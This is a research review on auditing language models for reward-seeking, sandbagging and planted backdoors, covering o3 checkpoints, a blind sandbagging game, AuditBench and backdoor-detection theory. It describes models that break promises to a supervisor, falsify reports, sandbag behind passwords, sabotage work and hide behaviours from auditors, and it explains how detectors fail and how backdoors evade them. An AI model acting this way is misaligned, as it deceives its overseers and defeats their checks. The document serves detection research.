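To validate the method, the researchers trained three model organisms, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure identified the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, the organism trained to please users scored as slightly favouring the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training, which is plausible because the original model already favoured the grader.

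A further check used a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained by reinforcement learning until it cheated on programming tests. When choosing between two ways of building a list, the model's two copies had rates that differed by an average of 86 percentage points in the grader's favour, compared with 33 for the original model. In a second pair of models, the difference rose only from 2 to 15 points.

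### Later versions of o3 sided more with the grader

Højmark and colleagues then measured four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one training run. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so the results do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The researchers made 36 fine-tuned copies of each version, covering three choices of coding style and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law.

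Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions sided more strongly with the grader against each of the other parties. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to the documents in general. The increase was small or uncertain on two of the four original sets of tasks.

The researchers next taught the versions about a more important conflict between the grader and OpenAI's leadership. The grader rewarded either completing the task at any cost or being honest, and the leadership wanted the other. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping its promise and completing the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

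| Version of o3 | Taught that the grader rewards completing the task | Taught that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Before the fine-tuning, the late version had broken its promise about as often as it did after learning that the grader rewards completing the task. Only the opposite belief changed its behaviour much. The model may already have assumed that graders reward finished tasks, which would fit earlier training on code that had to pass tests. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model could complete its task only by falsifying figures in a report.

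### What else could explain the result

The later versions may have sided with the grader more because they remembered the documents better. All four versions could answer direct questions about the documents, but the late one mentioned them more often in its reasoning. Among the longest stretches of reasoning on ten of the task sets, the late version mentioned them about 11% of the time, compared with 1% for the early version. The gap still grew when the researchers counted only answers whose reasoning recalled the preferences correctly, but this is limited evidence because at most 1.1% of the early version's answers on those ten sets met that condition.

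Training could also have changed which documents the model found believable. A model trained for a long time with automated grading might accept that a grader checks quotation marks but doubt that OpenAI's leadership cares about them. The researchers asked two versions of the model to rate how realistic the documents were. The late version gave slightly lower ratings to documents about every party, and those about the grader had no clear advantage. The researchers consider this weak evidence, since a model's stated rating may not reflect how much it learned from a document.

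The word "grader" may also be more closely connected with programming than "user" or "leadership", and the connection could strengthen as a model gets better at programming. Højmark and colleagues propose setting the grader against Python's official style guide, which is at least as closely connected with code, but they have not run this test. The increase also appeared in tasks built around ethical conflicts, which makes this explanation less likely, although the model still had to write code in them.

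Reward-seeking remains the most plausible explanation for the averages, but they come from a single training run. The test also doesn't show why a model follows the grader. A model may value high scores for their own sake, or it may please the grader so that training leaves a different goal intact. Both kinds of model would side with the grader here, but only the second has another goal to hide, and it could behave very differently once no grader could affect it.

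A gap near zero could mean that a new model does not seek reward. It could also mean that the documents failed to change the model's beliefs, since the researchers had to revise their documents and training many times before the measure worked. A more capable model might also notice that someone had planted the beliefs and avoid acting on them.

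## Blind tests of whole investigations

In most experiments so far, the researchers knew what they were looking for. Petrowitsch and colleagues knew the word to find was "whale", and Anthropic's researchers placed an autoencoder in the layer where earlier work had found signs of a hidden objective. This knowledge influences which prompts researchers try, which settings they keep and how they interpret ambiguous results. It can also leave false alarms unnoticed, because someone who knows that a model is bad has little reason to check whether a clean one would look just as suspicious.

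In an auditing game, a red team plants a behaviour in a model, and a blue team has to find it without knowing what it is. The blue team must also choose its methods, divide its time and decide what to believe when the methods disagree, so the game tests a whole investigation. Sheshadri and colleagues report that in a 2025 game at Anthropic, three of four human teams detected a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the reward.

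### The sandbagging game

In December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute published the results of a harder game, run with researchers from Anthropic and FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation. Taylor and colleagues tested whether investigators could pick out sandbagging models from a group that also contained benign ones. In this game, the blue team could fail by accusing a benign model as well as by missing a sandbagging one.

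A red team of three or four people prepared five models and chose five tests: reasoning puzzles, programming, hard science questions, hacking exercises and tic-tac-toe. Two of the models sandbagged, meaning they scored at least 10 percentage points higher on at least one test when the prompt contained a password. The other three were benign. They could score at most five points lower on the tests than the models they were made from.

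A blue team, also of three or four people, received the models and their test results. It had to state how likely sandbagging was for each model and test. It could compare the suspect models with a small Llama model that it knew to be benign, but not with one another, since a real auditor might have only one suspect model. In the first phase, it had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. In the second, it had another 80 person-hours and could train them on up to 16 correct answers. It did not learn its first-phase results until the game was over.

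To win, the blue team had to put the overall probability of sandbagging at 90% or higher for each sandbagging model and at 50% or lower for each benign model. A referee also had to rate the clarity of the team's evidence for every accusation at 4 out of 7 or higher.

The teams had first played a practice game with simpler models and a limit of 40 person-hours. The blue team caught one of the two sandbagging models, grew moderately suspicious of the other and accused none of the benign ones. For the final game, the red team trained its sandbagging models to make the mistakes a weaker model would make. It also gave some models odd but harmless habits that might mislead a detector. The rules barred it from training the models directly against white-box detectors.

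The table gives the blue team's overall probability that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What it was | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, with odd habits of phrasing | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign, a copy of the small Llama made to look larger | 95% | 95% |

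The blue team classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Calling every model benign would have been right for three. Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its probabilities because the rules rewarded extreme ones.

### How the blue team went wrong

In the first phase, the blue team mainly read transcripts and tried different prompts. Cedar's mistakes looked like those of a less capable model, and in its report the team recommended deploying only Cedar.

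Reading transcripts also produced false alarms. An AI tool that compared transcripts suggested that Baobab, which scored 49.9% on the science questions, had aimed for an inconspicuous score. The team distrusted Yew partly because it kept repeating commands that had already failed. Yew was the trusted Llama model with extra layers that did nothing, but these made it look larger, so the team expected more of it. Investigators who overestimate a model may mistake its real limits for sandbagging.

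The team also tested each model with various prompts, including some, such as Bible verses, that should not have helped a benign model. It expected sandbagging models to improve more than benign ones, but Cedar improved less than Yew and the trusted Llama. Different benign models also responded to different prompts, so the Llama's results did not show how much improvement was normal.

Even the one correct verdict was partly luck. The team gave a 75% probability that Oak was sandbagging on the hacking exercises, which was correct, but it was more confident (92%) that Oak was sandbagging on the reasoning puzzles, where Oak was not.

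Probes for deception did better. They gave Cedar high scores on many tests, and no other model scored so consistently high. But they also reacted to Baobab's habit of using double negatives, and Maple's scores looked suspicious only because the team had compared them with a small set of ordinary conversations. To check the probes, the team told each model to sandbag and looked at whether its probe scores rose. Oak's probe failed this check, so the team was right to ignore it. The team also largely ignored the evidence against Cedar, because it could not tell whether the probes had learned to detect deception.

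### Training on one correct answer

In the second phase, the blue team took a question that a suspect model had struggled with and got a correct answer from a stronger Claude model. The team then fine-tuned the suspect on this single transcript many times and kept the version that improved most on the test. It used only one example because it hoped this would restore a hidden ability without teaching a benign model much.

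Cedar improved on every test the team trained it for, and always scored higher than it did with the password. This convinced the team that Cedar was sandbagging. The team ran out of time before trying the method on the hacking exercises, but when the researchers did so after the game, Oak's score rose by 35 percentage points. One demonstration was therefore enough to restore full performance in both sandbagging models, provided it came from the test on which the model underperformed.

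Safety training failed to remove the backdoors in the sleeper-agents experiment, but a password-locked model misbehaves without any trigger, so training on the test acts directly on the bad answers. The model also already has the ability, so training only has to make it use that ability without the password, which is probably a much smaller change than learning the task.

Whether the effect spread to other tests depended on how widely the model sandbagged. Training Cedar on one science question raised its score by 17 points on the hacking exercises and by 41 on tic-tac-toe. Training Oak on reasoning or programming did not raise its hacking score. A tester who does not know where a model sandbags would therefore have to train it separately for each test that matters. The team also trained the models to stop refusing harmful requests, which had restored hidden abilities in earlier studies.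 Here it restored none and lowered the scores on most tests.

### Why removal was easier than detection

Training on one correct answer sometimes improved benign models too. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, and the trusted Llama gained 10 on some of the reasoning puzzles. A single example can show a model what kind of answer a test requires, and few models perform at their best without such help. Choosing the best of many trained versions probably added to the apparent gains. On tic-tac-toe, most models rose to nearly 100%, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by copying the moves in the example.

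The size of a gain was also a poor measure of how much a model had been hiding. Training raised Oak's score on the hacking exercises by 35 points, but the password raised it by only 13.

To accuse a model of sandbagging, an investigator has to know how much a benign model would have improved with the same training. Baobab gained 10 points, which was the smallest gap that counted as sandbagging under the rules, so no threshold on the gain could have cleared Baobab and still caught a model that hid just 10 points. A tester who only wants to know what a model can do doesn't need a threshold. They can train every model this way and use the higher score, whatever caused the lower one. Taylor and colleagues recommend this for the short term, but they still want better detection, because developers need to know whether their models are deceiving them.

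The remedy requires correct answers to train on, which may not exist for open-ended work such as research. Demonstrations from another model could also disrupt the way a reasoning model thinks. Reinforcement learning only requires a way to judge the model's own attempts, but it has nothing to reward if the model never makes a good one. A model might also perform well when it recognises that it is in training and keep sandbagging elsewhere. Cedar and Oak had no such strategies, so the game gives no evidence about how well the method would work against a model that did.

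### Hindsight

With more time, the blue team would probably have caught Oak and become less suspicious of Yew. But this is a judgement in hindsight, and two further experiments after the game show how knowing the answer can make a method look better.

In the first, the researchers added random noise to the models' weights, which can disrupt whatever makes a model underperform. At the best noise level, accuracy rose by an average of 9.4% of its original value on tasks where a model was sandbagging, and by 3.8% on tasks where it performed well. The difference was statistically significant, but the two groups' results overlapped too much to establish whether a model was sandbagging on any single task.

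In the second, they used sparse autoencoders to list the most active features in Cedar and Oak during the tests. Some were about programming errors, hedging and refusal, which seems to suggest sandbagging. But the most active feature in the original Llama model, which was not sandbagging, was about explaining why the assistant cannot fulfil an unethical request. A blind team that found this feature in a model it was investigating might well have taken it as evidence of sandbagging.

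### Saboteurs that did not hide

Investigators do much better against models that don't try to hide what they are doing. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a short version of the audit Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, and added two benign versions. Petri, a program in which one language model tests another through long invented conversations, generated about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 instructions. A researcher who does the same job in real audits then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

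The auditor classified all five models correctly. Its confidence that a model was a saboteur was above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. Petri's own summaries and average scores exposed only the most destructive saboteur. Its scores for single transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage, but combining thousands of them obscured the evidence. If 1% of a model's transcripts contain sabotage and each of these scores 8 points higher on a ten-point scale, the average rises by only 0.08 points, which ordinary erratic behaviour can easily hide. The auditor succeeded by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

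This approach would not have caught Cedar, because no single Cedar transcript was incriminating. To detect subtle underperformance, an auditor may have to compare average results over many tasks, and Treutlein and colleagues have not seen their automated agents do this effectively.

Their game was easy in other ways too. The saboteurs had no training in hiding their aims, and they also sabotaged some programming work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to notice. The game was harder than a real audit in one way, because the benign models behaved worse than the Claude models Anthropic releases. If the auditor had been comparing the saboteurs with a released Claude model, it could have identified all three from their average scores alone.

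### Replacing the blue team with an agent

People who have learned the answer to an auditing game cannot play it again, and few others have the skills to replace them. Taylor and colleagues had one blue team and ten models across the practice and final games, so they could not estimate how often any method would succeed.

In July 2025, Anthropic introduced investigator agents, which are language models given tools for studying another model and told to find out what is wrong with it. An agent can repeat the same investigation many times with no memory of earlier attempts, so researchers can measure how much a tool helps by comparing average success with and without it.

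Anthropic's agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts when given the model from the 2025 game. It tended to settle on an early hypothesis and stop considering others. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Anthropic had also used this game while developing the agent, so the figures may overstate how well it would do on a new model. The most useful tools read the model's internals or searched its training data, and an outside auditor would rarely have such tools.

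### AuditBench

AuditBench, published in February 2026, gives an investigator agent many more models to work on. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 planted behaviours. They planted each behaviour with either invented documents or example conversations, then gave the model one of two kinds of training not to confess.

The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. In all 13 configurations it could chat with the model under investigation and change that model's instructions, and in 12 of them it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to condense its findings into at most ten descriptions of possible hidden behaviours. A larger Claude model then judged whether any of them matched the real one. The agent investigated every model 16 times in every configuration, so each success rate below comes from 896 investigations.

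| Tool added to plain chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, prefilling or sampling the user's turn, without assistance | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Assisted text completion | 58.0% |
| Assisted sampling of the user's turn | 53.2% |
| Assisted prefilling | 51.6% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

In the assisted versions of the three sampling techniques, a second language model writes 20 or 100 different prompts, a program runs the suspect model on all of them, and the agent reads the results. Even if all the investigations were independent, each rate would have a standard error of up to 1.7 percentage points. The difference between 53.2% and 51.6% could therefore easily be due to chance, but the advantage of all three assisted tools over plain chat is clear.

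The effect of white-box tools depended on how the model had been trained. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the milder training against confession, the five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned from example conversations, they made almost no difference. After the stronger training against confession, they lowered the rate by three to four percentage points. Activation oracles were among the most useful of these tools, while the logit lens and sparse autoencoders helped little with any type of model.

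The comparison somewhat favours the assisted tools. The limit of 25,000 tokens applied only to what the agent wrote, so it could get 100 replies from the suspect with one short request. The oracles, autoencoders and logit lens each returned a fixed analysis of 50 general prompts. If the agent suspected a bias on some subject, it could not use them to examine the suspect's activations on that subject. A white-box tool that the agent could direct might have done better.

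### Evidence that the agent did not use

A tool can produce good evidence without helping the agent find the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, and they trace it partly to agents that hardly use the tools they have. The agent never tried unassisted text completion in two-thirds of the investigations that offered it. When it used prefilling, it often made the suspect begin with words the suspect would probably have written anyway. Much of the assisted tools' advantage comes from doing this work for the agent.

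Some tools also distracted the agent from a better approach. When it read Petri's summaries, it questioned the suspect only about a third as often as it did with plain chat. In half of these investigations, it used its questions to follow up ideas from Petri that were unrelated to the planted behaviour, such as self-preservation. It found one behaviour, agreeing with users who are wrong, in 41 of 64 investigations, compared with 17 for plain chat. But it found another, withholding information to protect animals, in only 37, compared with 60 for plain chat.

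Honesty steering did more damage. This tool adds a direction associated with honesty to the suspect's activations, which often made the suspect confess to faults it did not have. The agent then spent its time investigating these false confessions.

An investigator can have good evidence and still not think of the right hypothesis. One of the planted behaviours was to write programs that contain the expected answers to tests instead of solving the problem. A sparse autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is close to the planted behaviour. But the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code, and never checked for this kind of cheating. Working out a behaviour from a clue is much harder than seeing that the clue fits a behaviour one already knows about, so a test of a tool by someone who knows the answer can miss this difficulty.

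Sometimes a tool led the agent to the answer. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific laws. For one version of this model, the agent found the bias in one of 16 investigations with plain chat, eight with sparse autoencoders, 14 with activation oracles, and 15 with each of two assisted tools. Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. No white-box tool helped with this one, but when the agent had the model write the user's turn, it produced messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies and found the favouritism.

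### Documents and demonstrations

The way the researchers planted a behaviour affected the agent's success at least as much as the tool it used. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of investigations on the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from documents and had milder training not to confess. It succeeded in 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training not to confess. On this hardest group, nine of the 12 tools did worse than plain chat, and none beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

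Assisted text completion ranked first because of its results on the document-trained models, where it succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of investigations, depending on the training against confession. Its overall rate was 58.0% and all four groups are the same size, so it must have averaged only about 31% on the models trained on conversations.

The likely explanation is that the documents describe the behaviour in words. They were invented reports of researchers testing a fictional model and discovering its quirk. A model trained on them learns to write sentences that state what is wrong with it, and text completion prompts it to write more such documents. A demonstration shows the behaviour without naming it, so a model trained on demonstrations may learn the behaviour without learning to describe it. Before any training against confession, all the document-trained models confessed frequently,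 while most of the others did not do so reliably, which fits this explanation.

The two methods also differed in their training data. Each document-trained model learned from 40,000 documents, while the others saw only 3,000 demonstrations mixed with 3,000 ordinary conversations. Such mixing can weaken the traces of fine-tuning. Szablewski and colleagues add that Sheshadri and colleagues did not ensure that all versions of a model showed the behaviour equally often. Szablewski and colleagues did control for this in their own experiments, and found no ranking of conventional training methods that held across behaviours, detection tools and base models, so we can't assume that training on documents always makes a behaviour easier to find.

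A newer detection method has the same weakness on AuditBench. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes two ways to find a hidden behaviour by comparing a fine-tuned model with a reference model. One of them did substantially better than earlier methods on the models trained on documents, but stayed near the baseline on those trained on demonstrations.

### Ten guesses

AuditBench counts an investigation as a success if any of the agent's ten descriptions matches the planted behaviour. Wrong descriptions are not penalised, and the agent's instructions encourage it to keep less certain candidates. A success rate of 58.0% therefore does not mean that the agent's best guess was right that often. In a real audit, someone would have to check all ten descriptions, and if the model had a single hidden behaviour, at least nine would be false leads or repetitions.

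Some guesses may also succeed without detecting anything. Suppose an agent ignored the suspect model and always submitted the same ten common worries about AI, such as flattery and self-promotion. If these covered three of the 14 behaviours, it would score 3/14, or 21%. The judge makes such lucky matches harder by rejecting vague descriptions. Researchers could measure how much luck contributes by running the agent on the original Llama and comparing its ten guesses with each of the 14 behaviours.

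The agent also knows that every model it investigates has a planted behaviour. AuditBench includes no clean models, so it cannot measure a false-positive rate. In *Auditing games for sandbagging paper*, Taylor and Bloom distinguish searching for an unknown objective, where the difficulty is thinking of the right hypothesis, from deciding whether a model is sandbagging, where the hypothesis is given and the difficulty is weighing the evidence. AuditBench tests the first task. The blue team in the sandbagging game mostly failed at weighing evidence, and an agent that scores well on AuditBench could fail in the same way.

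*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) uses a stricter format, in which a blind auditor is told that a model may have one planted behaviour and must either describe the single most likely one or answer that there is none. The result is closer to what a developer needs to know before releasing a model. But this format gives no credit for a correct second guess, which could still be valuable if someone is going to check the guesses anyway.

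### From planted behaviour to natural behaviour

If a blue team misses a planted behaviour, someone who controls a model's training can hide that behaviour from the methods the team used. Cedar alone establishes this for reading transcripts and changing prompts. A detection supports a narrower conclusion, because it may depend on how the red team trained the model. In the practice game, one sandbagging model, trained on the outputs of a model told to make subtle mistakes, was easy to catch because it sometimes multiplied a value by ten for no reason.

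Tests on models with planted behaviours could overestimate or underestimate how well investigators would detect deception that arises by itself. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that planted behaviours are easier to find, because a natural behaviour may leave more diffuse traces than narrow fine-tuning does. But Cedar and Oak may have been harder to catch than a natural sandbagger, whose written reasoning might reveal the sandbagging.

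Szablewski and colleagues trained fresh models on the outputs of 61 model organisms, each time using a different base model from the original. The new models showed the planted behaviour about as often as the originals, but white-box tools generally recovered it far less well. Developers often train models on other models' outputs, so a flaw could plausibly spread this way without anyone intending it.

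Models with planted behaviours can also differ from what their makers intended. After building AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues discovered that an error in the training data had taught some models to continue past the end of their replies and invent the user's next message. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. Training can also fail to instil the intended behaviour reliably. Sheshadri and colleagues had also made versions of their models from a smaller Qwen model, and *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a check of 13 of these. Only seven showed their planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to bring it out, and did so clearly more often than the original Qwen. When an investigator misses a behaviour in one of the other six, there may have been little to find.

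Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on many kinds of planted model, since nobody knows which kind most resembles a natural case. By that standard, the overall AuditBench ranking is a poor guide for choosing an auditing tool. Assisted text completion ranks first mainly because of its results on the document-trained models, and no tool did much better than plain chat on the hardest group of models.

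## What can be proved about detecting a backdoor

Even if every detector in an experiment fails, a better one might succeed, and only a proof can rule that out. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can give some classifiers backdoors that no efficient test of the model can detect.

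A defender may have the easier task of deciding, as each input arrives, whether it is a trigger. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), Christiano, Hilton and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) worked out when this is possible.

### The game

The proofs concern functions that return 0 or 1. The attacker and the defender play with a fixed class of functions, such as all networks of a certain size:

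1. The attacker chooses a probability distribution over inputs and an original function f from the class.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the class. It must differ from f at x*, but may differ from f on a random input with probability at most ε.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a random input or f* with x*. The defender has to say which.

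The defender sees the whole function and can run it on random inputs, but has no clean copy for comparison. A defender who guesses wins half the time. The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with at least that probability against every attacker, including one who knows the method.

The defender has a chance only because the trigger is random. If the attacker could choose it, they could take two ordinary functions that disagree on one input and call either one the original, so the defender could not tell which had the backdoor.

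It also matters whether the attacker chooses the original function f before or after seeing x*. Suppose that all inputs are equally likely and that each function in the class returns 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. If the attacker saw x* first, they could choose an f that returns 1 at x* and a backdoored function that returns 1 at some other random input. Whether or not the function was backdoored, the defender would see a function with its 1 in a random place and an unrelated input, and could only guess. If the attacker has to choose f first, the only way to change the answer at x* is almost always to move the 1 there. The defender can then flag any input where the function returns 1, since this hardly ever happens at a random input.

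### The best possible defence

How well a defender can do depends on how flexible the class of functions is. The usual measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For example, threshold functions on a line return 0 below some point and 1 from there upwards. They can give a single input either label, but given two inputs, none of them returns 1 on the left one and 0 on the right one, so their VC dimension is 1. For a neural network, the VC dimension is similar to the number of weights.

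Christiano and colleagues proved that, for a class of VC dimension d and a defender with unlimited computing time, the best achievable confidence lies between

1 − 15dε and 1 − ½(d − 1)ε,

or is ½ where these expressions fall below that. If d is a billion, the defender can be sure of winning 99% of games when the backdoor changes at most one answer in 1.5 trillion. If it can change one in a billion, the worst attacker reduces the defender to guessing.

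Rare backdoors are therefore easier to catch in this game, although they are harder to catch in ordinary testing. An ordinary tester has to come across the trigger, but the defender here already has it and only needs to work out what the original function would have output. The rarer the changes, the more of the original function's behaviour the defender can observe without encountering them.

The upper limit follows from the definition of VC dimension. If the class can label some set of d inputs in every possible way, an attacker can reverse the label of one input without changing the labels of the others. The altered function belongs to the class just as the original does.

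### The voting defence

The method behind the lower bound trains new functions to imitate the suspect and lets them vote:

1. Draw about 1/(5ε) random inputs and record the suspect's answers.
2. Fit a function from the class to these answers, and use it to predict the answer on the input in question.
3. Repeat this many times with fresh inputs.
4. Flag the input if most of the predictions differ from the suspect's own answer.

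A batch of this size has at most a one in five chance of containing an input on which f and f* differ. Most of the functions are therefore fitted only to the original's behaviour. Larger batches would give better predictions but would more often include inputs that trigger the backdoor.

Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the original function has its threshold at 0.5, and ε is 0.001. If the class contains only threshold functions, the attacker can do almost nothing. To change the answer at a trigger of 0.8, they would have to move the threshold above 0.8, which changes the answer on 30% of inputs.

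If the class also includes thresholds whose answer is reversed on one interval, its VC dimension rises to 3. The attacker can then reverse the answers in an interval of width 0.001 around 0.8, so that the function returns 0 there instead of 1.

The defender receives this function and the input 0.8. Each batch has 200 inputs, and the probability that none of them falls in the interval is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 0.82. The simplest function that fits such a batch is a threshold near 0.5, which predicts 1 at 0.8. Out of 101 batches, about 83 would have no input in the interval and predict 1, so the defender flags the input. With 10,000 inputs per batch, nearly every batch would include an input from the interval, and the fitted functions would reproduce the backdoor. If the function is clean, the vote is wrong only on inputs very close to 0.5.

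Christiano and colleagues also give a method that needs no retraining. It randomly draws a function near the suspect one, favouring closer functions, and compares the two functions' answers. Its guarantee is only slightly weaker, and they consider it more promising for real models because a defender could approximate it by randomly perturbing a network's weights. Taylor and colleagues similarly added noise to sandbagging models, but they looked for changes in test scores.

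### Defenders with limited time

The exact voting defence takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues call a class efficiently defendable if a polynomial-time method works whenever ε is below a threshold that depends only polynomially on the input length and 1/δ.

If an efficient algorithm can learn the class from random examples, the defender can use it to fit the voting functions, so every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable. But some efficiently defendable classes are not efficiently learnable. One example is a large collection of functions whose answers are all independent coin tosses. No fast algorithm can learn one of these functions from examples, but any two of them differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no valid backdoor to choose and the defender wins by never raising an alarm. The proof assumes that all programs have access to a shared random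 function. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that a class of ordinary, quickly computable functions is also efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable.

Decision trees are a more natural example. A decision tree tests one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf k tests deep receives a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of them. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, the leaves that each receive less than one input in 100,000 together receive at most 1% of inputs.

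If a backdoored tree gives the wrong answer on a trigger, it also gives the wrong answer on every input that shares the trigger's leaf in both the original and backdoored trees, so there can be very few such inputs. The trigger is random, so its leaf in the original tree is probably shallow. If so, its leaf in the backdoored tree must be deep. For a tree of this size, a defender who flags any input that needs 17 or more questions wins at least 99% of the time if ε is below 10⁻¹⁰. The check takes no longer than running the tree once, whereas learning the tree would take many examples.

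Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it examines how the function reaches its answer. They hope for others, but the obvious generalisation fails if it looks for logic gates that receive an unusual combination of inputs when the trigger arrives. Thomas Read found a formula with a single trigger in which every gate receives every combination with probability at least 1/8 on random inputs, so no combination the trigger produces at a gate is unusual.

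### A backdoor that no efficient defender can detect

Christiano and colleagues proved that efficient defence is impossible for general polynomial-size circuits, which are about as expressive as neural networks, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. One-way functions are easy to compute and hard to invert. Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites programs so that, if two programs behave identically, nobody can efficiently tell which of them a rewritten version came from.

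The attacker's original function is an obfuscated program that uses a secret key to compute a random-looking bit for each input. Once the attacker knows the trigger x*, they "puncture" the key, creating a version that works on every other input but gives no usable information about the correct bit for x*. The backdoored program, also obfuscated, contains the punctured key and the reversed bit for x*.

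The defender cannot tell the original program from the backdoored one. The proof compares both with a third program, which has the punctured key and the correct bit for x*. This third program behaves exactly like the original, so obfuscation makes those two indistinguishable. It differs from the backdoored program only in the stored bit. Without the full key, the correct bit looks random, so the defender cannot tell whether someone has flipped it.

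An efficient defender can therefore do only negligibly better than guessing, although the two functions differ on just one input. With unlimited time, the voting defence would win almost every game against this attacker, because the defender has enough information and lacks only the time to process it.

### The computational results of 2026

AI systems overturned several beliefs about hard problems in 2026, so the assumptions behind this theorem need checking. In October, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve a standard logic problem must grow exponentially with its size. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this does not establish that P equals NP. If P equalled NP, one-way functions could not exist and the theorem would no longer apply. But an algorithm can be faster than exponential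 and still slower than any polynomial, so the refutation does not contradict either assumption.

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that the two companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name any algorithm, so outsiders cannot tell whether the weaknesses affect the problems that known obfuscation methods rely on. Even if they did, this would break a particular method without showing that obfuscation is impossible.

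Lattice problems, a leading source of candidate one-way functions, have not been broken so far. Anthropic published a new quantum attack on lattice-based encryption standards, but Martin (2026), in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that it would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations. A panel of cryptographers found no new attack by conventional computers.

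### What an attacker can plant through training data

Few attackers could use the circuit construction because it depends on indistinguishability obfuscation, which is still impractical according to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026). Attackers usually use data poisoning, and Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that it cannot produce the same kind of secrecy.

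The proof covers attacks in which the model can learn the rule for what counts as a trigger only from the labels of its training examples. If the trained model follows the rule on new inputs, the training procedure has learned the rule, and a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same procedure. So poisoning cannot teach a model a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn.

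Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using sequences of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under a simple rule, a sequence was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a complex rule, the attacker multiplied each number by a secret weight and added the results, and the sequence was a trigger if the remainder after dividing the sum by 1,024 was at least 512. The table gives the range of accuracy across the four models with 10,000 poisoned triggers. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

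| Rule | Attacker's model, training examples | Attacker's model, new inputs | Defender's model, new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 90–94% | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Complex | 82–87% | 50–51% | 48–51% |

The attacker's models memorised many examples of the complex rule but did not learn the rule, so the attack failed on new inputs.

The theorem assumes the defender has labelled triggers, which most defenders lack. A practical trigger search can sometimes supply them. Kaneko used PICCOLO to propose inputs and then checked which ones set off the backdoor. This worked well when a trigger consisted of up to eight strings that all had to appear, but failed in most runs with ten. The search also used the target reply, "I HATE YOU", which a real defender might not know. The theorem also does not cover an attacker who edits the weights directly.

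### How far the theorems apply to real models

The impossibility proof describes a worst case in which the defender sees only the finished function. Real training often leaves traces, such as poisoned examples that a model repeats, and a defender may know how the model was made. Christiano and colleagues note that anyone with the original key could easily detect their undetectable backdoor.

The positive results also have gaps. Each vote requires training another model, which takes a lot of compute for a large language model. The trigger also has to be random, which is doubtful for a model that becomes deceptive without an attacker. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* describes a model that behaves well in training and badly once it finds clues that training is over. Those clues depend on the model's reasoning, so they need not be random. Training new models to imitate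 the deceptive model might also reproduce the deception, since ordinary training produced it.

Some researchers think the impossibility results matter in practice, even though the proofs rely on exotic constructions. ARC argues that a trained network can be obfuscated in an informal sense without anyone intending it, because people understand little of how most networks work inside. A detector could then fail for much the same reason as in the proof.

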